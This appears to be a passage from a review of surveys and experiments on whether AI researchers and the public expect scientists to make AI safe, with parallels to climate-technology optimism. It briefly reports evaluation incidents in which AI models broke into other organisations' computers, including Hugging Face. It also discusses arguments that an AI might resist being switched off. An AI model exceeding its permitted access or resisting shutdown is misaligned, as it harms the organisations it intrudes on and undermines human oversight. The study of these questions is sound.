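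Other researchers saw safety as ordinary engineering. They said people would test AI systems, catch the faults and add safeguards before release, or that designers would not choose a goal with dangerous consequences. Some thought alignment doesn't need to be perfect. The most common replies to the argument that an AI might resist being switched off were that designers wouldn't give it an incentive to do so and that humans or other AI systems would keep watch.

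The reply about testing is the most complete of these, because it covers both finding the fault and finding it in time. It depends on tests revealing faults and being safe to run. In the incidents that AI companies disclosed in 2026, models broke into other organisations' computers during evaluations. Gates's interviewees could not have known that, and they were judging much weaker systems, more than eight months before ChatGPT was released.

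Many interviewees also thought that someone else was dealing with the problem. They believed that AI companies, governments or society already had rules and safety measures to keep things under control, or would in time. There is no count of how many held this belief, but answers to another question may reflect it. Gates asked some of the researchers whether they would work on alignment themselves. Of the 55 who answered, 13 were potentially interested. Some of the others said that it was not their problem, because they had other skills and priorities. Others wanted to see examples of the danger in existing systems first.

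People can say that a problem is someone else's job without believing that anyone will solve it. But a whole field can still come to rely on a small group by leaving the problem to them, without anyone checking whether the group is large enough. Gates told the Stanford audience that fewer people were working on the safety of advanced AI than on making AI more capable, and that the safety community was also growing more slowly.

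In the same talk, Gates anticipated an objection based on past success: "we've solved everything so far", and when a system fails, people can fix it and try again. The words were Gates's own, not a quotation from an interviewee. Gates replied that a system with a reason to avoid being switched off might not allow a second try. The fact that Gates saw a need to answer the objection suggests that it is a natural one, but doesn't show how many researchers hold it.

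People who have studied the problem sometimes make a more careful version of the argument. The research group AI Impacts interviewed several people who were relatively optimistic about AI safety, some of whom worked on it. *Takeaways from safety by default interviews* includes the claim that many technical problems seem as hopeless as AI safety does now and still get solved within about ten years. People can at least check this claim against the record. But the problems with the best record tend to be ones that researchers can state precisely, and nobody has stated precisely what it would take to make AI safe. Without such a statement, trial and error could produce fixes that only appear to work.

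Gates's interviews are the richest source on how AI researchers think about these questions, but the interviews' numbers are rough. One person sorted most of the answers into categories, and Gates did not check all of that sorting. Gates also skipped some questions with people who seemed frustrated or uninterested. The interviewees were 90% male, with an average age of about 31, and more than a third were doctoral students.

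### What researchers name when nobody suggests an answer

In June and July 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) invited 99,516 people who had published AI papers to take a survey, and received 4,260 usable responses. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The survey included the open-ended question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", which 3,718 people answered. The team tried sorting the answers with software but found the results unhelpful, so they sorted them by hand into 51 categories, assigning up to three to each answer.

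Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). About 126 people (3.4%) named existential risk, and 4.0% named alignment and control. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes reading thousands of these answers as the survey's main coder. Karanam concluded that the researchers' concerns were much more immediate than the extinction warnings in the news, but also that the language of existential risk had spread well beyond Silicon Valley.

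The 3.4% is a low estimate of how many researchers have AI catastrophe in mind, because the team spread related worries over several categories. Besides existential risk and alignment, these included advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). All five together come to at most 12%, which would be slightly more than malicious use. The share could be lower because one answer could fall into several categories and some answers were probably about milder harms. Worries about misuse were also spread over several categories, and nearly a quarter of answers mentioned at least one of them. The question also allowed only one worry, so the figures leave out researchers' concerns about extinction if they ranked them second.

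O'Donovan and colleagues suggest that some researchers think scientists are responsible for research and society is responsible for how people use the technology. Those researchers could expect science to do its part and still be very worried about misuse. But two-thirds of the researchers in the study thought that the creators of AI should be accountable for what their systems do in the world.

About half of the researchers (51%) agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at any intellectual task, is inevitable. Of this group, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. The researchers who thought AGI inevitable were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. The survey didn't include a question about why, but some of them may have assumed that the dangers would be dealt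 with during development, or they may simply have been enthusiasts.

In only 1.4% of the answers, or about 50, people said that nothing about AI worried them. In the example the team published, the person's reason was that AI is "just a software". Like the members of the public who thought that a programmed machine must obey, this person was calm because of a belief about what AI is.

### How often the expectation comes up unprompted

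None of the studies of the public reported a theme of scientists finding a way to make AI safe. The nearest theme, that humans will control AI, came from about 30 of the 1,101 people in Rethink Priorities' sample. Most of those whose answers Rethink Priorities published thought that people already had control or would have it automatically. The expectation that scientists will make AI safe was common among the AI researchers Gates interviewed, but they expressed it in reply to arguments Gates had just presented. The UCL team had no category for this expectation.

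People rarely say unprompted that they expect scientists to make AI safe, but the belief itself may be more common. The UCL team asked about worries, Moreira and colleagues about fears and hopes, and YouGov's interviewer about messages to company leaders, so people who assume that scientists will cope had little occasion to say so. Rethink Priorities' question gave them more occasion, because people who reject a warning have a reason to explain why the danger won't arrive, yet even there hardly anyone mentioned scientists. People also tend to leave out what they take for granted. Someone explaining why they aren't afraid of flying may talk about how few planes crash and never mention engineers.

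### Whether unfamiliarity explains low concern

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts about their beliefs and their knowledge of AI safety. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading conference, and about 10% responded. Roughly two-thirds of the respondents were academics, and about 9% were safety researchers. They rated nine statements that Field based on the objections in 42 of Gates's interviews.

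Like some members of the public, 35% of the experts agreed that "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", and 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own. A third of the experts had at most heard of the alignment problem, and 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would all have reasons to seek things like self-preservation.

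The experts who were least familiar with AI safety concepts were also the least concerned. Among those who knew scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than people) fairly well or very well, 15% thought that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. But the overall relationship was weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the view that people overstate catastrophic risks, and so accounted for only about 5% of the variation in that view.

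Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. If so, teaching experts about AI safety should make them more worried. But scepticism and unfamiliarity would also occur together if unworried experts don't bother to read about the subject. Some of Gates's interviewees said as much when they explained why they wouldn't work on alignment.

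The safety researchers in the sample make the pattern look stronger than it is among other experts. They know the terms from their jobs, and many probably chose those jobs because they were worried. They could have a large effect in a sample this small. About 25 people knew scalable oversight well, and about four of them believed in the off switch. If eight of the 25 were safety researchers who all rejected it, then four of the other 17, or 24%, believed in it. That is still below 41%, but with 17 people the gap could easily be due to chance.

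Field also had each expert read one of four short passages, assigned at random, and rate the statements again. Three were warnings about AI or other technologies, and the fourth was a news article about preventing misuse of AI that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. Concern rose slightly, but not by a statistically significant amount. This is weak evidence against the idea that unfamiliarity causes low concern, because only 87 people reached this stage, about 22 per passage, and a few minutes of reading does little to make anyone familiar with a field.

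A third possibility is that beliefs about AI's future drive both familiarity and concern. A researcher who thinks current methods will never lead to AGI has little reason to worry about it or to read about controlling it. Only 27% of Field's experts thought existing methods could produce AGI, and the safety researchers were much more likely to think so than the academics. In Gates's interviews, too, people who thought AGI would never happen were less likely to accept the arguments. This explanation fits the data at least as well as the other two, and all three could be true at once. It also implies that some researchers will worry more as AI becomes more capable, whether or not anyone teaches them about safety.

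For many of the researchers Gates interviewed, the conversation was an introduction to the subject, since only 41% had heard of AI alignment. About 63% of those who had heard of it called the first argument valid, compared with about 53% of those who hadn't. Gates wrote to 86 of the researchers five to six months later, and 51% of the 82 who replied said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. That effect wasn't necessarily more worry, and there was no comparison group. Some of the agreement during the interviews may also have been politeness. Still, 30 researchers who had never heard of alignment accepted the argument for its importance within an hour of first hearing it, so unfamiliarity alone can't explain why other researchers are calm.

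## Experiments that give people information about AI risk

People who spend a few minutes reading about AI catastrophe rate the danger somewhat higher afterwards. Nobody seems to have tested whether news of progress in AI safety makes people calmer. Many of the studies come from groups that want the public to worry more, and several have no comparison group, so it is hard to tell how much of the change came from the reading.

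### Headlines about catastrophe

The largest experiments come from the University of Zurich. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments on the common complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. The experiments were run in 2024 with 10,800 people from Prolific. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

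Some participants saw no headlines. The others read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about either AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that what the groups read would differ in topic but not in style.

People who read headlines about existential risks rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe than people who saw no headlines did. The difference on a five-point scale was 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, or about 7% and 6% of the scale's range. On a ten-point scale, the difference in the third experiment was 0.31 points, which was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing. The correction matters because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual 5% threshold,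 three or four of those would look significant by chance even if headlines had no effect.

The question about capability was also ambiguous because it asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the outcome. Someone could give a higher rating after deciding that a catastrophe was possible, without thinking it more likely. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this after the first experiment and added separate questions about likelihood and impact.

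The experiments showed little sign that reading about existential risks distracts people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risks rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as the critics would predict, but the difference narrowly missed significance after correction. In the third, larger experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Neither experiment showed that these readers thought immediate harms were less likely.

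In the third experiment, people thought immediate harms were more likely than catastrophic ones, regardless of what they had read. The question covered only the next ten years, so they may still have expected a catastrophe later. More surprisingly, they rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally. Many people may not have pictured the death of all humans, since anyone who did would presumably have rated its impact far above that of biased decisions.

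### Warnings and faith in safety testing

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, measured how far people think testing can prevent harm from AI, which is closer to belief in a technical solution. They mainly wanted to know whether describing AI in human terms changes people's opinions. It made little or no difference among 718 Americans who read neutral explanations of AI. Another 97 read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and major social harms, including a warning that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons.

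After reading the warnings, the 97 participants were less confident in safety testing. The researchers calculated that their data were about 37 times more likely if average confidence had changed than if it had not. Participants also became more negative about AI's effect on society, and the evidence for that was much stronger. The results were inconclusive for views on losing control of AI, which included whether people could still turn advanced systems off.

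The warnings may not have caused the drop in confidence. Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, and everyone got the same questions in the same order. If the later questions covered things that testing does badly, confidence would have seemed to fall whatever people had read. The 718 people who read neutral texts could have served as a comparison, but the researchers only tested whether the change among the 97 differed from zero. The result on AI's effect on society doesn't have this problem, because that question was the same both times.

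### Before and after the Harvard book talk

Kestin and Soares surveyed an audience at Harvard in March 2026, before and after a discussion of AI risk. Soares argued for about 13 minutes that advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then led a 35-minute conversation and raised counterarguments gathered from colleagues and from people in AI safety. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys.

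Their average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89, 29 people raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 did not change it. The share who strongly agreed that the risk of extinction should be a global priority went from 73% to 85%, and people also became slightly more confident in their estimates. Kestin and Soares found that the change depended on how much people had already heard about the subject:

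| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered their estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The groups had started with similar estimates, so different starting points don't explain why newcomers changed theirs more. Newcomers probably had less settled opinions, which fits Field's finding that a short passage about risk barely changed the views of AI experts.

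The fall among experts amounts to two people. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to appreciate some of the counterarguments, such as the idea that language models may be good at interpreting human goals because they learn from human writing. It would be informative if this technical reason for optimism had persuaded experts but not newcomers, but two people are too few to show that it did.

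Without a comparison group, the survey can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of having just heard a speaker make them. Some people may have felt expected to give a higher number, although the survey was anonymous. One of the two researchers was also the speaker and had a book to promote. The audience had chosen to come, and half of them are missing from the results, so the 6-point rise is not an estimate of how much the talk would change the general public's views. The survey does show that most of a receptive audience did not change their views after an hour of argument.

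### News articles and videos

The Existential Risk Observatory ran similar before-and-after tests on people who had not sought out a talk about extinction. *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication to the American and Dutch Public*, by Georgiadis, reports ten surveys of 50 people each, in which Americans and Dutch people on Prolific read an article or watched a video. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. When asked again to list three possible causes of extinction, 40% added AI or moved it up their list. Videos had more effect than articles.

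The group repeated its December 2022 test in April 2023 with 350 Americans and seven news items, and added a question about concern on a scale from 0 to 10. Existential Risk Observatory's *AI x-risk in the news* reports that average concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points after every item. Estimates of extinction risk rose by 4 to 11 points. The largest rise followed a *Time* article by Eliezer Yudkowsky that called for AI development to be shut down.

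People's views on policy also changed. In Existential Risk Observatory's *Unveiling the American public opinion on AI moratorium*, the share of respondents who said yes to a six-month pause by AI laboratories rose from 24% to 39%, and support for a government moratorium if the laboratories did not act rose from 22% to 35%. A reader objected that Prolific's American users are unusually liberal and educated and that the Observatory had not weighted its sample to correct for this.

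Concern rose by 7% to 15% of the scale, while perceived capability changed by 3% to 7% in the Zurich experiments. An article or video should have more effect than a few headlines. But the Observatory also asked people the same questions before and after a warning, so they could easily guess what the researchers hoped to see. A control group that read about something else would have shown how much of the rise came from this.

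The Observatory concluded that trusted news outlets are more persuasive. After an item from *The Economist*, 52% of participants added AI to their list or moved it up, compared with about 30% after the two items from Fox News, which fewer participants trusted. With 50 people per item, chance is an unlikely explanation only for gaps of about 19 points or more, and this gap is just above that. The items also differed in content. The Fox News video, which raised concern the least, was about the White House's response to worries about AI. Viewers may have distrusted the channel, heard less of the argument for danger, or found it reassuring that the government was responding.

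None of these tests measured whether the effects lasted. Georgiadis cites earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted.

Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, used a simpler method. He asked 100 Americans to read one of four short texts and then say how it had changed their views. Of these, 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks. However, people are poor judges of how much their own opinions have changed, and 20 of the 100 were Wilson's friends and family.

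### Whether warnings of extinction make people act

Some campaigners think warnings of extinction are a mistake because they may worry people without getting them to act. The Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to demand AI regulation, makes this case in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. It argues that years of prominent warnings have failed to produce a mass movement.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four of the messages, drawn at random, and picked the most and least compelling. Of the six themes, jobs ranked first overall and existential risk last, but the detailed results are less uniform than the paper's summary suggests. Existential risk ranked last or second-last in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

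This method ranks the 18 messages against each other, so it doesn't measure whether any of them would persuade people to sign a petition. Each theme had only three messages, so one badly written message could lower the score of the whole theme. This happened with mental health, where a line about an AI therapist made the average much lower. Focus groups also raised a problem with the winning theme, jobs. People cared about jobs but tended to see retraining as their own responsibility rather than a political matter.

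A randomised trial in Britain supports the same conclusion. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay arguing that campaigners should lead with nearer harms, describes the trial, a March 2026 study of 3,467 adults by the Social Change Lab. Participants read about different harms from AI, and the researchers measured their willingness to act on an index where environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58 and human extinction 14. The index appears to be relative, so the 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people were willing to act. Over a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action.

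These results don't contradict the Zurich experiments, because people can believe a danger is real without being willing to act on it. Together, the studies suggest that warnings of extinction change beliefs a little but are less effective than other messages at getting people to act. The evidence doesn't show that these warnings fail to mobilise people at all. The Observatory found more support for a pause after people had read or watched material about existential risk, though its study had no control group and supporting a pause in a survey takes no effort.

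The research firm Engagious also looked for messages that would win support for AI safety rules. In dial tests, participants turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each part of a script. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds with separate groups of conservative and liberal men and women. The late July script cited warnings from Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The August script instead described how OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, and both groups found catastrophe much more plausible.

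Engagious gives no sample sizes or scores, and it also changed other parts of the script. For example, the August version admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction, which may have made sceptics more receptive. Still, an event would plausibly persuade people who distrust the executives warning them. Most participants had not heard of the incident before their session, so it may have influenced that September's polls less than the news coverage would suggest.

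### The missing test of reassurance

Engagious also tested an optimistic script, but participants did not believe its claims that AI would bring rapid gains in health, food production and the economy, or that it would solve the problem of its own energy use. The energy claim promised a technical fix for electricity demand rather than for catastrophe. The headlines about benefits in the Zurich experiments also described what AI could do for people rather than efforts to make it safe.

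Two other studies come closer. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), AI researchers and members of the public were asked to imagine working at a company whose largest AI model had feelings. Some read that there were safeguards against painful experiences, some read that there were none, and some read nothing about safeguards. All then rated their support for the project. The same design would work for catastrophe, but this experiment was about protecting the AI. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments in which telling people that scientists agreed increased their support for beneficial uses of AI. It also examines whether the effect depended on "collective scientific efficacy", roughly people's faith in what scientists can achieve together. But support for beneficial AI doesn't measure how safe people think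 AI is.

No published experiment appears to have told people about progress in AI safety research, or about technological dangers that scientists removed in the past, and then measured their fear of AI catastrophe or support for regulation. When the Observatory published its first results, a reader did suggest telling people that researchers were working on the problem and what progress they had made, then asking whether society should fund more of that work.

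Some people dismiss the danger by appealing to the past. Wilson often heard from friends and family that people always fear new technology and the predicted catastrophe never comes. People who say this are claiming that the earlier fears were false, not that scientists removed real dangers. Wilson had some success replying that no law of nature guarantees humanity's survival, and that nuclear risks fell because people took them seriously. These are one campaigner's impressions, but an experiment could test both the argument and the replies.

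A direct test would randomly assign people to read one of four texts of similar length: an accurate account of progress in AI safety, an accurate account of its unsolved problems, the story of a past danger that scientists helped to remove, or something unrelated. Right after reading and again a month later, participants would rate how likely they think it is that scientists will find a solution, find it in time and see it applied, how likely a catastrophe is, and how strongly they support regulation. The researchers would need roughly 300 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.25 points on a five-point scale, about the size of the effect in Zurich, assuming a standard deviation of 1.1 points.

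The text about unsolved problems is essential because researchers who used only reassuring texts could wrongly conclude that assuming scientists will succeed doesn't affect how much people worry. People who already assume this would learn little from a reassuring text, so their worry might not change. The text about unsolved problems should make them more worried, because it undermines their reason for being calm. People who are calm because they think AI will never be powerful should react less to either text.

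The answers on regulation would test for moral hazard, which here would mean that people who read about progress become less willing to support safety rules because they are relying on the remedy. Researchers have already studied moral hazard in experiments on climate technology. Two findings suggest that the effect would be small. Engagious found that participants supported its proposed rules whether or not they worried about future catastrophe. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey from a group that campaigns for regulation, found majority support for binding oversight however it framed the question, and 86% support for a guaranteed off switch. If people want such rules for other reasons, reassuring them about extinction may not reduce their support.

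## Studies of faith in technical solutions to climate change and other problems

Researchers have studied the belief that science will remove a danger far more for other problems than for AI, and most of all for climate change. Pollsters have measured how common the belief is, and psychologists have tested why people hold it and whether it makes them do less about the danger. The poll percentages don't apply to AI, but the studies help show which questions measure the belief well and how people react to news of a remedy.

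### Science as the answer to any problem

The most general question comes from Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion survey. Its report *Science and Technology* states that in 2010, 22% of people in the EU agreed that "science and technology can sort out any problem", while 57% disagreed. The results were almost the same in 2005 (21% and 58%).

The word "any" makes this a very strong claim. Someone who expects scientists to stop climate change and cure cancer, but not to end war or loneliness, should disagree with it. The 22% figure therefore probably understates how many Europeans would expect scientists to solve a particular problem.

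Countries differed widely. In Finland and France, 78% disagreed. Turkey, which is outside the EU, was the only country surveyed where a majority agreed (63%). It also had the highest share of respondents (49%) who agreed that scientific advances would make the Earth's natural resources inexhaustible. Turkish respondents may have had more faith in science, or they may have been more willing to agree with statements in general. National opinion can also change quickly. In Romania, agreement that science can sort out any problem fell from 51% to 39% in five years.

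People can value science highly without thinking it can solve everything. In the 2010 survey, 66% of people in the EU agreed that science and technology make life healthier, easier and more comfortable, three times as many as thought science and technology could sort out any problem. People who were very interested in science were slightly more likely to reject the second claim (60%) than people with no interest (52%). In 2024, 83% of EU citizens said the overall influence of science and technology was positive, according to the European Commission's *Do Europeans trust science*.

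Trust in scientists is also fairly high around the world. Viktoria Cologna and colleagues surveyed 71,922 people for *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (2025) and found average trust of 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5. About 78% of people thought scientists were qualified to do important research, but only 57% thought most scientists were honest. Americans similarly rate AI scientists as more competent than trustworthy. Neither result measures whether people expect scientists to succeed at a particular task.

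One American survey found a related confidence that someone will step in when science is in trouble. *What We Don't Know About Public Perceptions of Science*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a poll of 1,017 adults in April 2025, when the US government was cutting research budgets. Nearly half thought private organisations could adequately fill the gaps. Only 15% said they could give specifics about the cuts, so many of those who expected private money to replace the lost funding can't have known much about what was being cut.

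### Whether technology will solve climate change

The Pew Research Center has asked Americans several times whether technology will solve the problems that climate change causes. The share who expect this has ranged from 20% to 55%, but Pew has changed the question so often that the figures don't form a trend. In 2015, Pew had people choose between technology solving the problem and major changes in how people live. A year later, *The Politics of Climate* asked about the two separately. The 2021 survey in *Gen Z, Millennials Stand Out for Climate Change Activism* went back to a choice. Pew Research Center (2023) also used a choice, but only for people who thought climate change was at least a somewhat serious problem. In the latest survey, reported in *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (Kennedy and Pula, 2026), Pew asked only people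 who thought climate change was doing at least some harm in the United States, and had them rate how likely each outcome was.

| US survey | Form of the question | New technology will solve most of the problems | Major changes to how people live |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Choice between the two | 23% | 66% |
| 2016 | Separate questions, next 50 years | 55% | 61% |
| 2021 | Choice between the two, 50 years from now | 46% | 51% |
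| 2023 | Choice between the two, 30 years from now; the 24% who saw no serious problem were not asked | 23% | 52% |
| 2026 | Separate ratings, 30 years from now, by people who see harm | 20% extremely or very likely, 44% somewhat likely | 50% extremely or very likely, 35% somewhat likely |

Confidence appeared to fall from 46% in 2021 to 23% in 2023, probably mostly because in 2023 Pew left out people who weren't worried. In 2021, 81% of Republicans who did not see climate change as an important personal concern chose technology. If the 24% left out in 2023 had chosen technology at the same rate, they would have added about 19 points and brought the total to 42%, close to the 2021 result. The two groups are not identical, so this is only a rough check.

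This suggests that many people who say technology will solve climate change don't think it is much of a problem. They may choose technology only because they find it the more agreeable of two answers. A poll that asked all adults whether scientists will make AI safe could be misleading in the same way, because people who think AI will never be dangerous could agree without expecting scientists to prevent any harm.

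Making people choose between technology and changes to everyday life also seems to affect which party looks more optimistic about technology. In 2021, 66% of Republicans chose technology and 69% of Democrats chose changes to everyday life. But when Pew asked about technology separately in 2016, a majority of Democrats expected it to solve most of the problems, compared with 46% of conservative Republicans. In 2026, when people again rated technology separately, the parties largely agreed that it was not very likely to do so. Republicans who choose technology over changes to everyday life may therefore be rejecting the changes more than expressing faith in technology.

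The 2026 result can also support opposite headlines. Of those asked, 64% thought it at least somewhat likely that technology would solve most of the problems, but only 20% thought it extremely or very likely. Apparently, most people who see climate change as harmful consider a technical solution possible, but few are confident of one.

Outside the United States, most people also expect to have to change how they live. Across the 40 countries in Pew's 2015 survey, a median of 67% expected major changes, while 22% thought technology would solve climate change. Jordan was an exception, with 46% choosing technology and 40% choosing changes. In Japan, 36% chose technology.

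A longer American survey series covers adapting to climate change rather than stopping it. In Muhlenberg College's *2023 National Energy and Environment Survey* (2023), 35% agreed that humans will be able to adapt to a hotter climate without significant changes to their lifestyles, up from 30% in 2011. Nearly two-thirds disagreed in both years. The statement doesn't mention science, but people who agree with it presumably expect something, such as air conditioning or better crops, to make those changes unnecessary.

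### Expecting an invention but not a solution

Many people in the climate polls evidently think technology can help but doubt that it will be enough. According to Kennedy and Pula, about half of US adults think large technology companies can do a lot to reduce the effects of climate change. In 2023, Pew Research Center found that 42% of Americans expected machines to be removing large amounts of carbon dioxide from the air within 30 years, and 45% expected countries to use technology to cool the oceans and influence the weather. Yet only 23% chose technology as the more likely solution to most of the problems.

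Among Democrats, 50% expected the carbon-removing machines, compared with 34% of Republicans. Democrats were also much more worried about climate change, so expecting a technology to arrive doesn't necessarily stop people from worrying.

People are even more doubtful that governments will act. In March 2026, only a quarter of Americans thought that countries, including their own, would do enough to avoid the worst effects of climate change. The share of Democrats who thought countries would not do enough rose from 51% in 2022 to 69% in 2026, during which time the Trump administration withdrew from international climate agreements and weakened limits on emissions from power plants. Confidence that a danger will be dealt with can therefore fall because of politics, even if people trust engineers as much as before.

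People can also expect a solution without thinking that scientists already have one. In Pew's 2016 survey, 19% of Americans said that climate scientists understood very well the best ways to address climate change, while 55% expected new technology to solve most of the problems within 50 years. So at least 36% expected technology to solve most of the problems but didn't say that climate scientists understood very well what to do. Some may have been thinking of engineers or companies, but others were probably extrapolating from the general progress of technology. People could likewise expect AI to be made safe without having heard of any method for doing it.

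### Hope in people's own words

People readily mention technology when researchers ask what gives them hope. In *Understanding what Australians find fearful and hopeful about climate change*, Mackay, Klas and colleagues (2026) report asking 299 Australians on Prolific in December 2021, in two open questions, what made them fearful about climate change and what made them hopeful. The researchers sorted the answers about hope into three themes: other people changing their attitudes and habits; progress, technology and innovation; and, less commonly, climate change as an opportunity to improve society.

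Within the theme of progress, some people took hope from scientists hard at work, and others from renewable energy, for which Australia has plenty of sun. One woman hoped for solutions that would not require people to change their habits. A 47-year-old man wrote that "surely there must be some scientific and technological solutions" that people would eventually use. He named no technology, and the word "surely" suggests he relied on a general sense that science finds answers. A few people cited past examples, including a woman who recalled how countries had dealt with the hole in the ozone layer.

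One 21-year-old man clearly distinguished between finding a solution and using it. He wasn't afraid of climate change itself, because he believed humans could invent solutions, but he was afraid of greed among the upper classes and corruption in the government.

In the AI surveys, by contrast, members of the public hardly ever mentioned scientists making AI safe. This may be partly because climate change has visible remedies, such as solar panels, while few people could name a technique for keeping AI under control. But Mackay and colleagues also asked what made people hopeful about a danger, which invites them to think of solutions, and none of the AI studies did that. To find out how common this expectation is for AI, a researcher would have to ask people what makes them hopeful that an AI catastrophe won't happen.

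The Australian study doesn't report how many people's answers fit each theme, and its sample was younger and more educated than the country as a whole. More than nine in ten accepted that humans are causing climate change, so the answers come mostly from people who thought there was a problem to solve.

### Whether fear strengthens faith in science

Some psychologists think people believe in science partly because it comforts them. According to the theory of compensatory control, people who feel they have little control over their lives make up for it by believing more strongly that something else keeps the world in order. This could be God, a strong government or the steady progress of science. In experiments published in 2010, the psychologist Bastiaan Rutjens and colleagues made some people feel less in control and found that these people believed more strongly in human progress.

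*Scientific faith* (Farias, Newheiser and colleagues, 2013) tested whether stress and thoughts of death have a similar effect on belief in science. The researchers wrote ten statements, which people rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). One was "All the tasks human beings face are soluble by science", which is close to the Eurobarometer item. Most of the others were about science as a source of knowledge, such as the claim that the scientific method is the only reliable way to gain knowledge.

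In the first experiment, 52 rowers filled in the scale shortly before a race and 48 others at a training session. The rowers about to race were more stressed and scored higher on belief in science, averaging 4.03 compared with 3.54. The researchers hadn't assigned rowers to the two groups at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Rowers about to compete might also have been thinking about their equipment and scientific training methods, although the researchers expected rowers to think about those more during training.

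The second experiment did use random assignment. Of 60 staff and students at two British universities, about half wrote about their own death and the rest about dental pain. Those who wrote about death then scored 3.94 on belief in science, and the others 3.41. Because the sample was so small, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0.07 to 0.99 points, so the true effect could be large or almost nothing.

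Later failures to replicate related experiments are a further reason for caution. In 2018, Suzanne Hoogeveen and colleagues repeated a well-known compensatory control experiment in the United States and the Netherlands, and found no evidence that reminding people that they lack control strengthened their belief in a controlling God. Many Labs 4, a project in which many laboratories ran the same study, failed to reproduce a classic finding that writing about death makes people defend their country more strongly. Neither project measured belief in science, so they don't refute Farias and colleagues' finding, but they cast doubt on the methods behind it.

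Even if the finding is right, it doesn't show that frightened people expect science to save them. Farias and colleagues point out that someone can trust science as a way of understanding the world and still be deeply pessimistic about the future. They also tested whether threat raises belief in science, but not whether that belief then makes people feel better.

If the theory applies to AI, fear of AI should increase people's faith in science, and that faith should in turn reduce their fear. The first effect would produce a positive correlation between fear and faith and the second a negative one, so they would partly cancel out in a survey that measures both only once. This could be a further reason, besides the influence of expert warnings, why Eom and colleagues found so little relationship between faith in science and perceived risk from AI. Only an experiment, or a survey that follows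 the same people over time, could separate the two effects.

### Whether people who expect a remedy do less

In 2011, the environmental psychologist Robert Gifford listed the psychological barriers that keep people from acting on climate change and called them "dragons of inaction". One was "technosalvation", a form of moral hazard in which people believe that technology will solve the problem and that they therefore don't need to change what they do.

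Meijers and Rutjens tested most directly whether belief in scientific progress makes people less likely to act themselves, in a series of experiments published in 2014. They found that people who had read that science was making rapid progress were less inclined to behave in environmentally friendly ways. They proposed that belief in scientific progress makes the world seem more orderly, so people feel less need to act.

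Mackay and colleagues cite earlier research that similarly found that people who strongly believed technology would solve climate change felt less personal responsibility, saw less risk and were less engaged. This association doesn't establish whether the belief came first. People who don't want to give up driving may adopt a belief in technology because it excuses them from doing so.

*Optimistic bias in updating beliefs about climate change* (Kube, Huhn and Menzel, 2025), a German study that followed people over time, tested whether they adjusted their estimates more in response to good news than to bad. Participants were given 20 scenarios about harm from climate change. For each one, they estimated how likely the harm was, saw the scientific projection, and then estimated again. A projection lower than their first estimate counted as good news.

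Among 407 people who also answered a questionnaire four weeks later, those who had adjusted more to good news reported less environmentally friendly behaviour, even when the researchers controlled for earlier behaviour. The effect seems to be small, and an earlier study of 109 people, which measured everything at once, did not find it. The study supports the general idea that people who favour reassuring information do less, but it doesn't test technosalvation, because the good news was that the danger was smaller than people had thought, not that scientists had found a remedy.

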